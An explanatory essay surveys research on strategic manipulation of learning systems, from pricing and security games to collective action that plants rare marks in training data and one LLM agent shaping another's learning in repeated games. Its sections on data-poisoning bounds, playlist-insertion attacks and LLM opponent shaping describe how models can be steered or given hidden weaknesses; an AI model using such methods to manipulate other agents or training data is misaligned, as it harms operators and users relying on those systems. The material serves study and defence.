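It is easier to measure what people give up when they are playing for money. In the ultimatum game, which economists use to study fairness, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum with a responder. Both get their share if the responder accepts, and nothing if she refuses. People often refuse offers of less than about 30% of the sum, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

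Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked whether people refuse offers more often when an AI is learning from them. In their first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds, responding in each to an offer of a share of $10. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and half came from an AI and half from another person. All the players knew they could come back for a second session within a few weeks. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in that session, and said nothing about training to the other 103.

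People who thought they were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than people who did not. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more about the same. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

Refusing unfair offers cost players very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the player had earned in it, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked and nothing otherwise. If each amount appeared equally often, a player who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and one who refused every unfair offer could expect 12.5 cents. The 5-cent difference is about 20 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate of $8.50.

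A selfish player might even have come out ahead by refusing, provided that she came back for the second session and her choices actually influenced the AI. The bonus in that session was 15% instead of 5%, so if it worked the same way, a rise of only about 33 cents in the AI's average offer would have made up for the loss.

The second experiment tested this explanation with 335 people. Of these, 127 expected to meet the AI they were training, 107 knew that only other participants would meet it, and 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups refused unfair offers more often than the third group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. They also refused some offers of $4, which cost them slightly more.

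So people will give up a little money to change how an AI treats somebody else. This is a problem for the break-even condition if it includes only the participant's own gains. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people want AI to be fair, but they also mention reciprocity, since players might have hoped that somebody else was training an AI on their behalf. They point out that people may be less generous with larger sums. The design also has a weakness. Only players in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and some may have refused unfair offers because they felt watched.

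Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same change across five experiments, whether or not players stood to benefit. When the researchers invited players back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still refused more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If they are right, people can keep making sacrifices to influence a system after their choices have stopped affecting it.

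The persistence also makes it less certain why the players refused in the first place. A forward-looking participant should go back to accepting small offers once no AI is learning from her choices. The researchers didn't ask players about their motives, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In the same article, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The university also writes that fairness could cost players "a few bucks", although in the 2023 experiments it cost them cents.

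The team's next study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), separated planning from principle by having the AI respond to offers instead of making them. Some players expected to make those offers in a later session. The profitable plan for them was to accept every offer, because they would get money now and teach the AI to accept small offers, which would let them keep most of the money later.

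Players refused unfair offers anyway. Refusing cost them money immediately and was likely to reduce their earnings in the later session too, so no discount factor in the break-even condition could justify it financially. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. But a player who had thought it through and wanted the AI to reject unfair offers would also have refused, even knowing that she would be the one making them in the later session.

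## What happens when the participant and the operator want opposite things?

In most of the examples so far, a listener and her music service both want her to hear songs she likes. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests over price, because every pound a buyer saves is a pound the seller doesn't receive. If the seller's software uses a buyer's past decisions to learn what to charge her, she has a reason to make those decisions misleading.

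### A buyer who holds out

Suppose a shop offers the same product once a day to one buyer, who values it at 8, though the shop doesn't know this. Its software charges 6, but if she refuses the first offer, it permanently cuts the price to 4. Over ten days, she gains 2 a day, or 20 in total, if she always accepts. If she refuses only the first offer, she gains nothing that day and 4 on each of the other nine, or 36 in total.

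The shop takes 60 in the first case and 36 in the second. It loses 24 while she gains only 16, because neither benefits from the missed sale on the first day. Refusing costs her 2 today and gains her 2 on each later day, so by the break-even condition it is worthwhile if her daily discount factor is above about 0.5.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. When somebody opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions the space on it. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is higher. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the winner pays the minimum price, and the same advertiser may bid for the same seller's space thousands of times a day.

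### Measuring what the seller loses

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the revenue it loses by not knowing the best price from the start. The standard version compares the seller's revenue with what the best single price would have earned in hindsight, taking the buyer's responses as given. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

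Amin and colleagues point out that this standard is nearly useless against a buyer who plans ahead. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 8 refuses every price above 1, so the software gradually learns to charge 1. The software's regret is small because 1 was the best price given her responses, even though she would have paid nearly 8. An algorithm that dropped its price to 1 sooner would have even lower regret.

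They therefore define strategic regret as

*T* × *p\** × Pr(*v* ≥ *p\**) − the seller's actual revenue,

where *T* is the number of rounds, *v* is the buyer's value and *p\** is the best fixed price against an honest buyer, who accepts whenever the price is no more than the good is worth to her. In the ten-day example, *p\** is 8, so an honest buyer would have paid 80. The shop's strategic regret is 20 if she always buys and 44 if she refuses once.

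### Why the buyer's patience matters

One algorithm that Amin and colleagues propose starts at the highest price anybody might pay, cuts it slightly after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. With 10,000 rounds, their formula makes each cut about 1%. If the price starts at 10 and the buyer values the good at 8, one can calculate when she should start buying.

| Buyer | Refusals before she buys | Price she then pays | Seller's strategic regret |
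|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 23 | 7.95 | 600 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 per round | 32 | 7.27 | 7,500 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 92 | 4.00 | 40,300 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 263 | 0.73 | 72,900 |

The seller could have earned at most 80,000, so it does well against the impatient buyer and earns almost nothing from the most patient one. Amin and colleagues summarise a buyer's patience as her horizon, the sum of her discount factors over all rounds. This horizon is about 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds for the last three buyers in the table. They prove that the algorithm's average regret disappears in the long run if the horizon is small compared with √*T*, which is 100 here.

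A better algorithm would reduce the seller's loss, but only up to a point. Amin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is a buyer who causes a strategic regret of at least a twelfth of her horizon, with values scaled so that the highest possible is 1. If she doesn't discount the future, her horizon equals *T*, and the seller's average loss per round doesn't approach zero, however long they trade.

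A buyer who values the good at 8 can copy everything that a buyer who values it at 4 would do. If copying gets her lower prices, the seller can stop her only by also treating the buyer who values it at 4 worse. The proof reduces the series of sales to a single sale by picking a round at random, with early rounds more likely if the buyer values later rounds less. Her incentives are the same in this single sale as in the series. Therefore, if the buyer is as patient as the seller, the seller gains nothing from the history it has collected.

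A buyer who is less patient than the seller cares mostly about the early rounds, while the seller cares about all of them. The seller can penalize early refusals, find out what the good is worth to the buyer, and use that information in later rounds, which hardly matter to the buyer. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient in this way, since an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release.

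### Making a refusal expensive

A natural way to find how much a buyer values a good is binary search, in which each price splits the remaining range in half. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show how badly this works against a strategic buyer. If values range from 0 to 10, the first price is 5. A buyer who values the good at 8 refuses, and the software rules out values above 5. It offers 2.5 next, and every later price is below 5. She gives up a gain of 3 once, and the software cannot correct its mistake because it never tries the prices that would reveal it.

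Their solution is to offer a refused price several more times before lowering it. In the ten-day example, the shop could insist on 6 for five days before cutting the price to 4. Holding out would then gain the buyer 5 × 4 = 20, no more than she gets by buying every day. If her discount factor is 0.8, three days at 6 are enough to make holding out worse than buying.

More generally, Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that if the seller offers a refused price *r* times, a buyer with value *v* will refuse a price *p* below her value only if

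*v* − *p* < *γ<sup>r</sup>* × *D* ÷ [(1 − *γ*)(1 − *γ<sup>r</sup>*)].

Here *D* measures how far the price could move afterwards, combining the largest possible fall after a refusal with the discounted rise after a purchase. With a discount factor of 0.8, a *D* of 5 and ten offers, she lies only about prices within about 3 of her value. With twenty offers, that range shrinks to about 0.3.

This is a kind of delayed learning, and it hurts honest buyers as well. A buyer who values the good at only 5 has to refuse the price of 6 for five days before the shop offers her a price she will accept, and the shop loses five days of sales. Mohri and Muñoz Medina limit these losses by combining the repeated offers with a search that needs few refusals.

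Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, reduces the loss further with an algorithm that never lowers its price, so a buyer who refuses can at most stop it from rising. Its regret grows in proportion to log log *T*, which is also the best possible rate against an honest buyer. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, log log *T* is about 2.6, compared with about 36 for the method of Mohri and Muñoz Medina and 1,000 for the steadily falling price. The constants can be large, though, and all these results hold only if the buyer discounts the future.

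The seller's patience matters too. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) assumes that the seller knows how values are distributed among buyers and can commit to a pricing rule. If the buyer and seller discount future rounds at the same rate, the seller can do no better than charge the same price in every round. For values spread evenly between 0 and 10, that price is 5. Half of buyers accept it, so the seller earns 2.5 per round on average.

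Vanunts and Drutsa found that a seller could earn more than this if the two sides discounted differently, even when the buyer was the more patient one. The seller should then offer a "big deal", in which the buyer either pays upfront for every round or gets nothing. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.9, the seller's is 0.5, and trade never ends. A fixed price of 5 per round is worth 5 to the seller on average. A single upfront price of 50 attracts the same buyers and is worth 25. The buyer has nothing to manipulate, because the seller hasn't learned anything about her.

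When the buyer is less patient than the seller, the best pricing rule changes the price in response to her decisions. Vanunts and Drutsa had to find this rule numerically.

These results assume that the buyer knows the seller's algorithm and, in most of them, that the good is always worth the same to her. They show what a capable buyer could do, but give little evidence of how many buyers do it. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found strategic bidding in search advertising. This suggests that advertisers plan, although bidding strategically in an auction isn't the same as influencing what a pricing algorithm learns.

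Sometimes the participant's software learns and the operator tries to exploit it. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) considers bidders who use no-regret algorithms against an auctioneer who can change the auction from round to round, and looks for algorithms that are robust to a strategic auctioneer.

### The ratchet effect

Factory workers faced a similar problem long before software set prices. Suppose an employer pays £1 per piece. An ordinary worker makes 40 pieces a shift, and a skilled one can make 60. If the employer sees anyone make 60, it cuts that worker's rate to 60p from the next shift. Over ten shifts, a skilled worker who does her best earns £60 once and £36 nine times, a total of £384. If she makes only 40 pieces a shift, she earns £400 for less work.

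Economists call this the ratchet effect. Workers hold back because good results lead to higher targets or lower pay, and these changes, like a ratchet, move in only one direction. Both sides lose in the example. If the employer could convincingly promise never to cut the rate, the worker would make 60 pieces every shift and earn £600, and the employer would get 50% more pieces at the same cost per piece. But once the employer knows she can make 60, it is tempted to break the promise. The pricing models avoid this problem by assuming that the seller announces its algorithm and sticks to it.

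In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found that workers held back substantially when they couldn't change employers and employers couldn't replace them. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured the workers or the firms. This makes sense because a worker with other offers can show her ability without fear of a pay cut, and a worker who could be replaced risks losing her job if she hides it.

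We can't infer from a laboratory result how common the effect is in real workplaces. The result does suggest that the shop's buyer would be less troublesome if other buyers wanted the same goods, because by refusing she would lose the goods without lowering the price. In the models above, the seller has only one customer.

### Pretending to be a different attacker

Security agencies use similar models to decide where to send patrols. In these models, the defender announces how often it will guard each target, and an attacker sees this and picks a target to attack. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, it can try different patrols and learn from the attacker's responses.

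*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can mislead a learning defender by acting as though he wanted something else. In the paper's example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 at target A and 1 at target B. The attacker gains nothing if he attacks the guarded target.

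If the attacker is honest, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3/4 from either target. By assumption, he breaks ties in the defender's favour, so he attacks A, and the defender's expected loss is 1/4.

Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were also worth only 1 to him. The defender learns to divide the guard's time equally between the targets. The attacker then attacks A and expects a payoff of 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2. An attacker who truly valued the targets equally could behave the same way, so the defender cannot detect the deception.

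Gan and colleagues leave out what the attacker loses by pretending while the defender is learning, because they expect learning to be quick and its results to last. We can estimate this loss in the example. If the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time and B 40%, an honest attacker would choose A and expect 1.2. The pretender has to choose B and expects only 0.6, so he gives up 0.6. He then gains 0.75 from the new patrol on every later attack, so a reasonably patient attacker recovers the loss almost at once.

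They prove that in these games the attacker can do no better than trick the defender into playing its "maximin" strategy, the safest one for a defender that knows nothing about what the attacker wants. The defender could have calculated that strategy without any observations, so it gains nothing from learning, like the seller facing an equally patient buyer.

The defender can protect itself by not always playing the strategy that looks best. In the example, it could guard A half the time and B 49% of the time whenever the attacker seems to value them equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would then prefer B, so the pretender has to attack B too. He expects only about 0.5 from this, less than the 0.75 he would have got by being honest. Gan and colleagues show how to compute the best policy of this kind efficiently, and their policies reduced the defender's losses considerably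 in randomly generated games.

### When the defence is harder, or unnecessary

The same trick works outside this special type of game. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol only one of two conservation areas and a poacher whose preferences depend on black-market prices. Sometimes the poacher values both areas equally, and sometimes the first is worth nine times as much to him as the second. A poacher who prefers the first area gets 0 on average if he is honest. If he imitates one who values both equally, he gets 1, and the ranger's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

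The ranger can fix this by changing the patrol slightly so that a poacher who values both areas equally attacks the second one. A poacher who only pretends to value them equally would have to attack the second area too, and would do worse than if he had been honest. (The paper gives his payoff as −1, but its own figures give −1/3.) The change lowers the ranger's average payoff by only 0.005 when the poacher does value the areas equally, and restores it to the full 1/2 when he doesn't.

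Gan and colleagues prove, though, that finding the best policy, or even a reasonably good approximation, is computationally intractable in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The attacker's task may be easier. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in several versions of the learning process, the attacker can always compute a pretence that is at least close to the best one.

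Patience affects these games much as it affects pricing. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work in which a patient defender could get truthful responses from an attacker who discounted the future. The 2023 paper studies something closer to the opposite case, where the responding side is more patient.

Deception can occasionally help both sides, even in a game with conflicting interests. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. If the second player pretends to value cooperation for its own sake, the first feels safe to cooperate, and each loses 1 instead of the 2 they would lose if both betrayed.

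### Agents that learn from each other

A software agent that learns by trial and error treats other agents as part of its environment. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone who controls one agent could teach another a chosen behaviour without tampering with its rewards, observations or code.

In the simplest example, the learner gets a reward of 1 for choosing the same action as its partner, 0 for choosing a different one, and *r*, a value between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. Normally the partner always picks the same action, so the learner picks it too. An attacker who controls the partner wants the learner to do nothing. The partner can disrupt the learner most by choosing between its two actions at random, which reduces the learner's expected reward for trying to match to 0.5. The learner will then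 do nothing if *r* is 0.6, but if *r* is 0.4 it will keep trying to match, and nothing the partner does can stop it.

An attacker who could edit the rewards would simply raise *r*. Attacking only through behaviour is harder, and Mohammadi and colleagues prove that no efficient general method can tell whether such an attack is possible, unless the same conjecture is false. They define the attack's cost as how far the partner departs from its usual behaviour, since a large change is easier to notice. This differs somewhat from the short-term cost in the break-even condition, because an agent can behave very differently without earning any less.

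In one of their simulations, which is close to the shop example, the learner manages a warehouse and decides how much stock to buy, while the attacker controls customer demand. The attacker tries to teach the manager to keep no more than seven items. The attacks were harder when the learner was less good at finding its best response, and when the attacker controlled the partner's behaviour only part of the time. This suggests that a participant who supplies a small share of an agent's experience has correspondingly little power over it.

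In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later found that, in simulated environments, an outside agent could leave a learning agent with a hidden weakness that seriously harmed its later performance. The outside agent used only legitimate moves, some of them against its own interests.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried something similar with language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, played simple repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the baseline, each copy was retrained after every 20 rounds to increase its own score, and the copies learned to betray each other.

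The researchers then made one copy forward-looking by updating it only after five such episodes, so its training rewarded the total score across several of its opponent's updates. It also received a running count of how earlier rounds had ended. This copy learned to steer its opponent into patterns of play it could exploit. In games where cooperation suited both players, the same method led to more cooperation.

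The forward-looking copy influenced its opponent only through its moves, so this is behavioural manipulation by a software agent. But it learned this over hundreds of rounds of training, against an opponent that kept retraining on their games. A language model that keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next gives a manipulator much less opportunity to influence it. Each player also had only two possible moves, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger models would find such strategies without training designed to produce them.

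### Discounts for full baskets

The best field evidence on shoppers comes from Alibaba, the Chinese retail company. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 sellers. Researchers randomly offered some customers discounts on eligible products already in their shopping carts.

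The discounts doubled sales of the promoted products on the day they were offered. Over the following month, customers who had received them looked at more products, bought more often, put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts, and paid lower prices than customers who hadn't. These effects extended to sellers who had not offered those customers a discount.

The researchers assigned the discounts at random, so the discounts must have caused the change in behaviour, but the reason for the change is less certain. Customers may have filled their carts in the hope of further offers, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or because the cart was a convenient place to keep things they liked. They could have got the lower prices by waiting for discounts or by shopping around more carefully.

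The experiment also doesn't show that customers changed what a model learned. A shopper who knows that full carts attract discounts can exploit a fixed rule, as the borrower did when she paid down her credit card. To show that customers manipulated a model's learning, researchers would need evidence that people left goods in their carts to change later offers, and that a pricing model changed those offers in response. It is also unclear whether Alibaba lost overall, since the same customers were buying more often.

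### Drivers who log off together

In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that ride-hailing drivers were raising fares at Reagan National Airport (*Uber, Lyft drivers manipulate fares at Reagan National causing artificial price surges*). Several times a night, drivers waiting there turned off their apps together for a minute or two. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised the price, and the drivers logged back on to accept the higher fares.

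The report is good evidence that a group of drivers did this at one airport. We can't tell from it how much they gained, because a plane full of passengers might have pushed fares up anyway. Each driver gave up very little by logging off for two minutes, as long as the others did the same. A driver who stayed online could have taken the next passenger while everyone else waited.

In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) analysed ride-hailing prices at 137 locations in 59 urban areas and found patterns that artificial shortages would produce. This makes it less likely that the Washington drivers were unique. But the researchers inferred the shortages from prices, so they couldn't tell whether drivers had agreed to log off or were unavailable for some other reason.

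It is also doubtful whether the drivers changed what any model had learned. A surge price depends on the number of drivers available at that moment, so logging off can raise it even if the software learns nothing. If the company later used data from those evenings to predict demand at the airport, the false shortages could affect its forecasts too, but neither source shows that this happened. The same question applies when delivery workers collectively decline low-paid orders.

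Passengers pay the higher fares, so a company that takes a percentage of each fare earns more per ride. It earns less overall if enough passengers take the train instead.

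## How many participants does it take to change what others are shown?

A few skips can change a listener's own recommendations, but they have almost no effect on the shared model, which is trained on everybody's data. People who want to change what strangers see therefore usually need to form a collective, a group of participants who coordinate their behaviour to change what a model learns. A collective can be far smaller than 1% of a service's users (more than six million people on Spotify) if it targets something on which the model has little other data.

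### Eight extra stars

Suppose a film site recommends to newcomers any film with an average rating of at least 4 stars. A small documentary has 40 ratings that average 3.8. If eight of the people who gave it 4 stars had given it 5 to help it find an audience, the average would be 4.0 and the site would recommend it. A blockbuster with 40,000 ratings and the same average would need 8,000 such people. In both cases a fifth of the raters have to exaggerate, but the documentary needs only eight people, which is less than 0.001% of the users on a site with a million.

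Over-rating the documentary does the eight little harm. The site may overestimate how much they like documentaries and show them a few too many. The newcomers risk more. Those who like the documentary better than whatever it displaced benefit, but the rest waste an evening because the eight misjudged what other people would enjoy.

### A bound on success

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how a collective's success depends on its size. In their model, each participant supplies one data point with features *x* and a label *y*, and a company trains a classifier to predict the label from the features. On a platform for freelancers, *x* might be a résumé and *y* a skill such as "database expert".

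The members agree on a mark, such as an unusual character that no client would notice, and on a target label *y\**. Each member adds the mark to her résumé and gets her label recorded as *y\**. Success, *S*(*α*), is the probability that the trained classifier would give *y\** to a randomly chosen person's résumé if it carried the mark. Hardt and colleagues prove that

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *α*)/*α*] × [((1 − *ε*)*Δ* + *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*)] × *ξ*.

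| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | The collective's share of the data | 0.01 |
| *ξ* | The share of ordinary data that already carries the mark | 0.0001 |
| *Δ* | The largest lead that any other label has over *y\** among ordinary data with the mark | 1 (the worst case) |
| *ε* | How far the classifier's probabilities may be from the true ones | 0 (a perfect classifier) |

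For a collective of 1%, the first fraction is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The second is 1 in this example, so success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or about 99%. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 already has the mark, the guarantee falls to about 90%, and if one in 100 has it, the guarantee falls to 1%. If the mark is even more common, the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing. A less accurate classifier also weakens the guarantee slightly, from 90% to about 88% when *ε* is 0.1 and one résumé in 1,000 has the mark.

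Among 100,000 résumés, 1,000 belong to members, and all of these have both the mark and the target label, "database expert". Only about ten of the other 99,000 have the mark. The marked résumés therefore give a classifier 1,000 examples in favour of "database expert" and at most about ten against. The guarantee is slightly below 100% because résumés also differ in other ways, and for a few kinds of marked résumé, non-members' examples might outnumber members'.

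Rearranging the formula gives the critical mass, the smallest collective that reaches a given level of success. If the mark normally appears on one résumé in 10,000, then 0.1% of the data, or 100 people out of 100,000, is enough for 90% success.

A lone participant generally can't achieve much just by using a rare mark, because a real model usually won't learn a pattern from a single example. According to the formula, if nobody else uses the mark, *ξ* is zero and success is certain for a collective of any size, as long as *ε* is below 0.5. But a classifier that hasn't learned the pattern has an *ε* of 0.5, which makes the denominator zero, so the bound no longer applies. For the model to learn the pattern, the participant generally needs other people to repeat what she did.

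Members often can't choose their own labels, for instance because clients or the platform assign them. In a second strategy, therefore, only members who already have the target label add the mark. Success depends on *p*, the lowest probability of the target label for any ordinary résumé. With a perfect classifier, it is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)*ξ*/(*pα*). In the same example, this minimum is 91% if *p* is 0.1 but only 51% if *p* is 0.02. If some résumés practically never belong to database experts, it is hard to make the classifier label them that way by adding a mark.

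Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a real freelancing platform. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different kinds of collectives. When members could change both résumé and label, altering fewer than 100 résumés (about 0.3%) gave near-perfect success. When they could change only the résumé, they needed to alter a few hundred. The mark's position in the résumé hardly mattered, provided that the mark was unique. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they were better at picking up rare patterns.

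The researchers also replaced the labels of some ordinary résumés with random ones, and the collective then needed fewer members. Its influence had been competing with other patterns the model could learn from the data about those résumés, and the random labels weakened those patterns.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, uses a simple revenue model to connect the tag to earnings. If being promoted is worth *β* to a freelancer, and the mark itself doesn't affect how clients see her, members gain at least *S*(*α*) × *β* on average. With promotion worth £200 a month and success at 90%, that is £180 a month. The calculation assumes the platform can promote any number of people. If its front page has room for only 20, each member who gets there takes somebody else's place.

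### One song, in the right place

The résumé mark helps only people who use it. Fans who want strangers to hear a singer have a harder job, because the strangers won't do anything to help. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a method in which each fan adds just one agreed song to an existing playlist. The playlists average 66 songs, and nobody creates fake profiles.

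The study simulated fans' actions using a million playlists that American Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017. The researchers inserted a new song into a random sample of the playlists, trained a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used for its customers, and looked at what it recommended for playlists that weren't used in training.

They measured success by amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that contain it. An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the data.

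| Playlists with the song | Amplification if fans put it anywhere | Amplification if fans put it after their rarest song | Other playlists that get the song, with the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The model learns which songs tend to follow which. Close to half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a fan who puts the new song straight after one of these supplies all the evidence about what follows that track. Fans who put the song anywhere spread their effort over many contexts. In most of them the song doesn't make the list of recommendations, and it gains nothing by just missing. Always putting it in the same position, such as first or fourth, was almost useless.

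At best, the song was recommended 25 times as often as it appeared in the training data, and about 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of appearances. The paper is inconsistent about how many playlists this took, giving as few as 60 (0.006% of the training data) in its introduction but about 245 (0.025%) in its results section. Both are tiny groups, but the effect is also small in absolute terms. With 60 playlists, an amplification of 25 means that the song reaches about one playlist in 650.

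Larger collectives did better with a second method, putting the song just before popular ones. When a collective controlled 2% of playlists, the amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of other people's playlists.

The first method requires fans to know which of their songs are rare, but only the operator has the full counts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner instead used the public play counts on Spotify's website in 2024, at least seven years after the users had made the playlists. A collective of 1% still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a collective of 0.1% got about half.

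The effect on other listeners was small. Even when the collective had more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's appearances displaced a song the listener would have wanted. Songs of every level of popularity lost recommendations, but no other song's recommendations changed nearly as much as the promoted song's. Members gave up almost nothing, since each had only an extra song in one playlist, presumably a song she liked, and her own recommendations were as accurate as before.

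The researchers suggest that an amplification of 25 might turn $40 of royalties into $1,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and it is generous because listeners find songs in many ways besides recommendations. The simulation also stops after the model's first recommendations. On a live service, listeners who didn't like the song would skip it, and the next version of the model would learn from those skips. Real fans also differ from a random sample. A folk singer's fans probably have similar playlists, so they might easily reach other folk listeners but hardly anyone else.

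### Mistakes and rivals

In the playlist study, everyone followed the instructions perfectly and nobody else was trying anything similar. Real groups are less coordinated. *Sync or Sink* (2025) notes that it is difficult to coordinate people who use different devices and to teach them what to do on the platform. It treats poor coordination as noise and derives lower limits on what a collective can still achieve.

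The original bound gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 300 of the 1,000 freelancers use the wrong character, the effective collective shrinks from 1% to 0.7%. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 has the mark, guaranteed success drops from 90% to about 86%. The drop is small because the remaining members still far outnumber the ordinary résumés with the mark. It would be larger for a group that had only just reached its critical mass.

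A second collective can greatly reduce the first one's success. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments with language classifiers and recommenders in which a collective with nearly 100% success on its own could fall to nearly 25% when another was active. Collectives could interfere with each other without intending to, and sometimes they helped each other by accident.

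Two groups could clash by adopting the same symbol. If 600 freelancers use a small star to mean "database expert", and 900 others, who have never heard of them, use it to mean "web designer", a classifier that sees the star will usually predict "web designer". The first group's effort will have been wasted. An uglier symbol would have served that group better, because others would have been less likely to choose it.

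Groups can't easily plan for this because they rarely know which other groups are acting. For classifiers, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. They point out that real collective action has usually been fragmented, even among people with the same broad aims. For example, two drivers' groups in one city may both want better pay but ask their members to do different things.

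### Letting others do the declining

Even a well-coordinated group may have trouble keeping its members. If everyone gets the benefit, each person does best by letting the others make the sacrifices. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits the economist Mancur Olson with the best-known account of this problem, called free-riding. Fans in the playlist study have little reason to free-ride, since adding a song is hardly a sacrifice. In the résumé example, a freelancer could wait until the company had trained its model, then copy the mark and get the tag without having helped to create it.

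In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, the largest food-delivery service in the United States, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They asked drivers, mainly through Facebook groups, to decline any order that paid less than $7.

Suppose an order starts at $4 and costs a driver $3.60 in fuel and wear on the car. The app offers it to a random waiting driver, adds 25 cents after each refusal, and may offer it to the same driver again. Members accept only at $7, while other drivers accept any price. A member therefore gets the order only if the app picks members 13 times in a row. With 100 drivers waiting, the expected profit from the order is as follows.

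| Waiting drivers who are members | Expected profit for each member | Expected profit for each non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.4 cents |
| 50 | Almost nothing | 1.3 cents |
| 90 | 1.0 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 100 | 3.4 cents | – |

When half the drivers join the campaign, practically all the work goes to the other half, at better pay than before. When 90% join, members earn more than they would have without the campaign, but non-members earn about twelve times as much as members. Each member would be better off leaving, and if enough of them leave, pay returns to its original level. Over a whole evening, the gap would be smaller than the table shows, because non-members drive off when they accept orders, so members make up a larger share of the drivers still waiting.

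Declining orders does pay when drivers are scarce. If there is never more than one driver free, a member who declines gets the same order back at a higher price each time, until it reaches $7. If deliveries take half an hour, she makes $6.80 an hour after costs, while a driver who accepts everything makes 80 cents. Nobody can free-ride on her refusals, because she benefits from them herself. Drivers could make declining pay in the same way by agreeing to work in shifts, so that fewer were waiting at once.

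DoorDash, and perhaps its customers, would pay for the higher fees, and dinner would arrive later if a dozen drivers had declined the order first. But as with the drivers who logged off together at the airport, refusing an order may not change how the software prices later ones. If a fixed rule adds 25 cents after each refusal, the next order starts at $4 again, and drivers have to repeat the refusals for every order. When fans influence a trained model, by contrast, the effect lasts at least until the model is next trained.

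### Rating a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots often let people rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may use the ratings to train later versions. One person's ratings should have no noticeable effect among so many, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that is true. It assumes a user who can choose what to ask and how to rate the replies, but can't write the replies.

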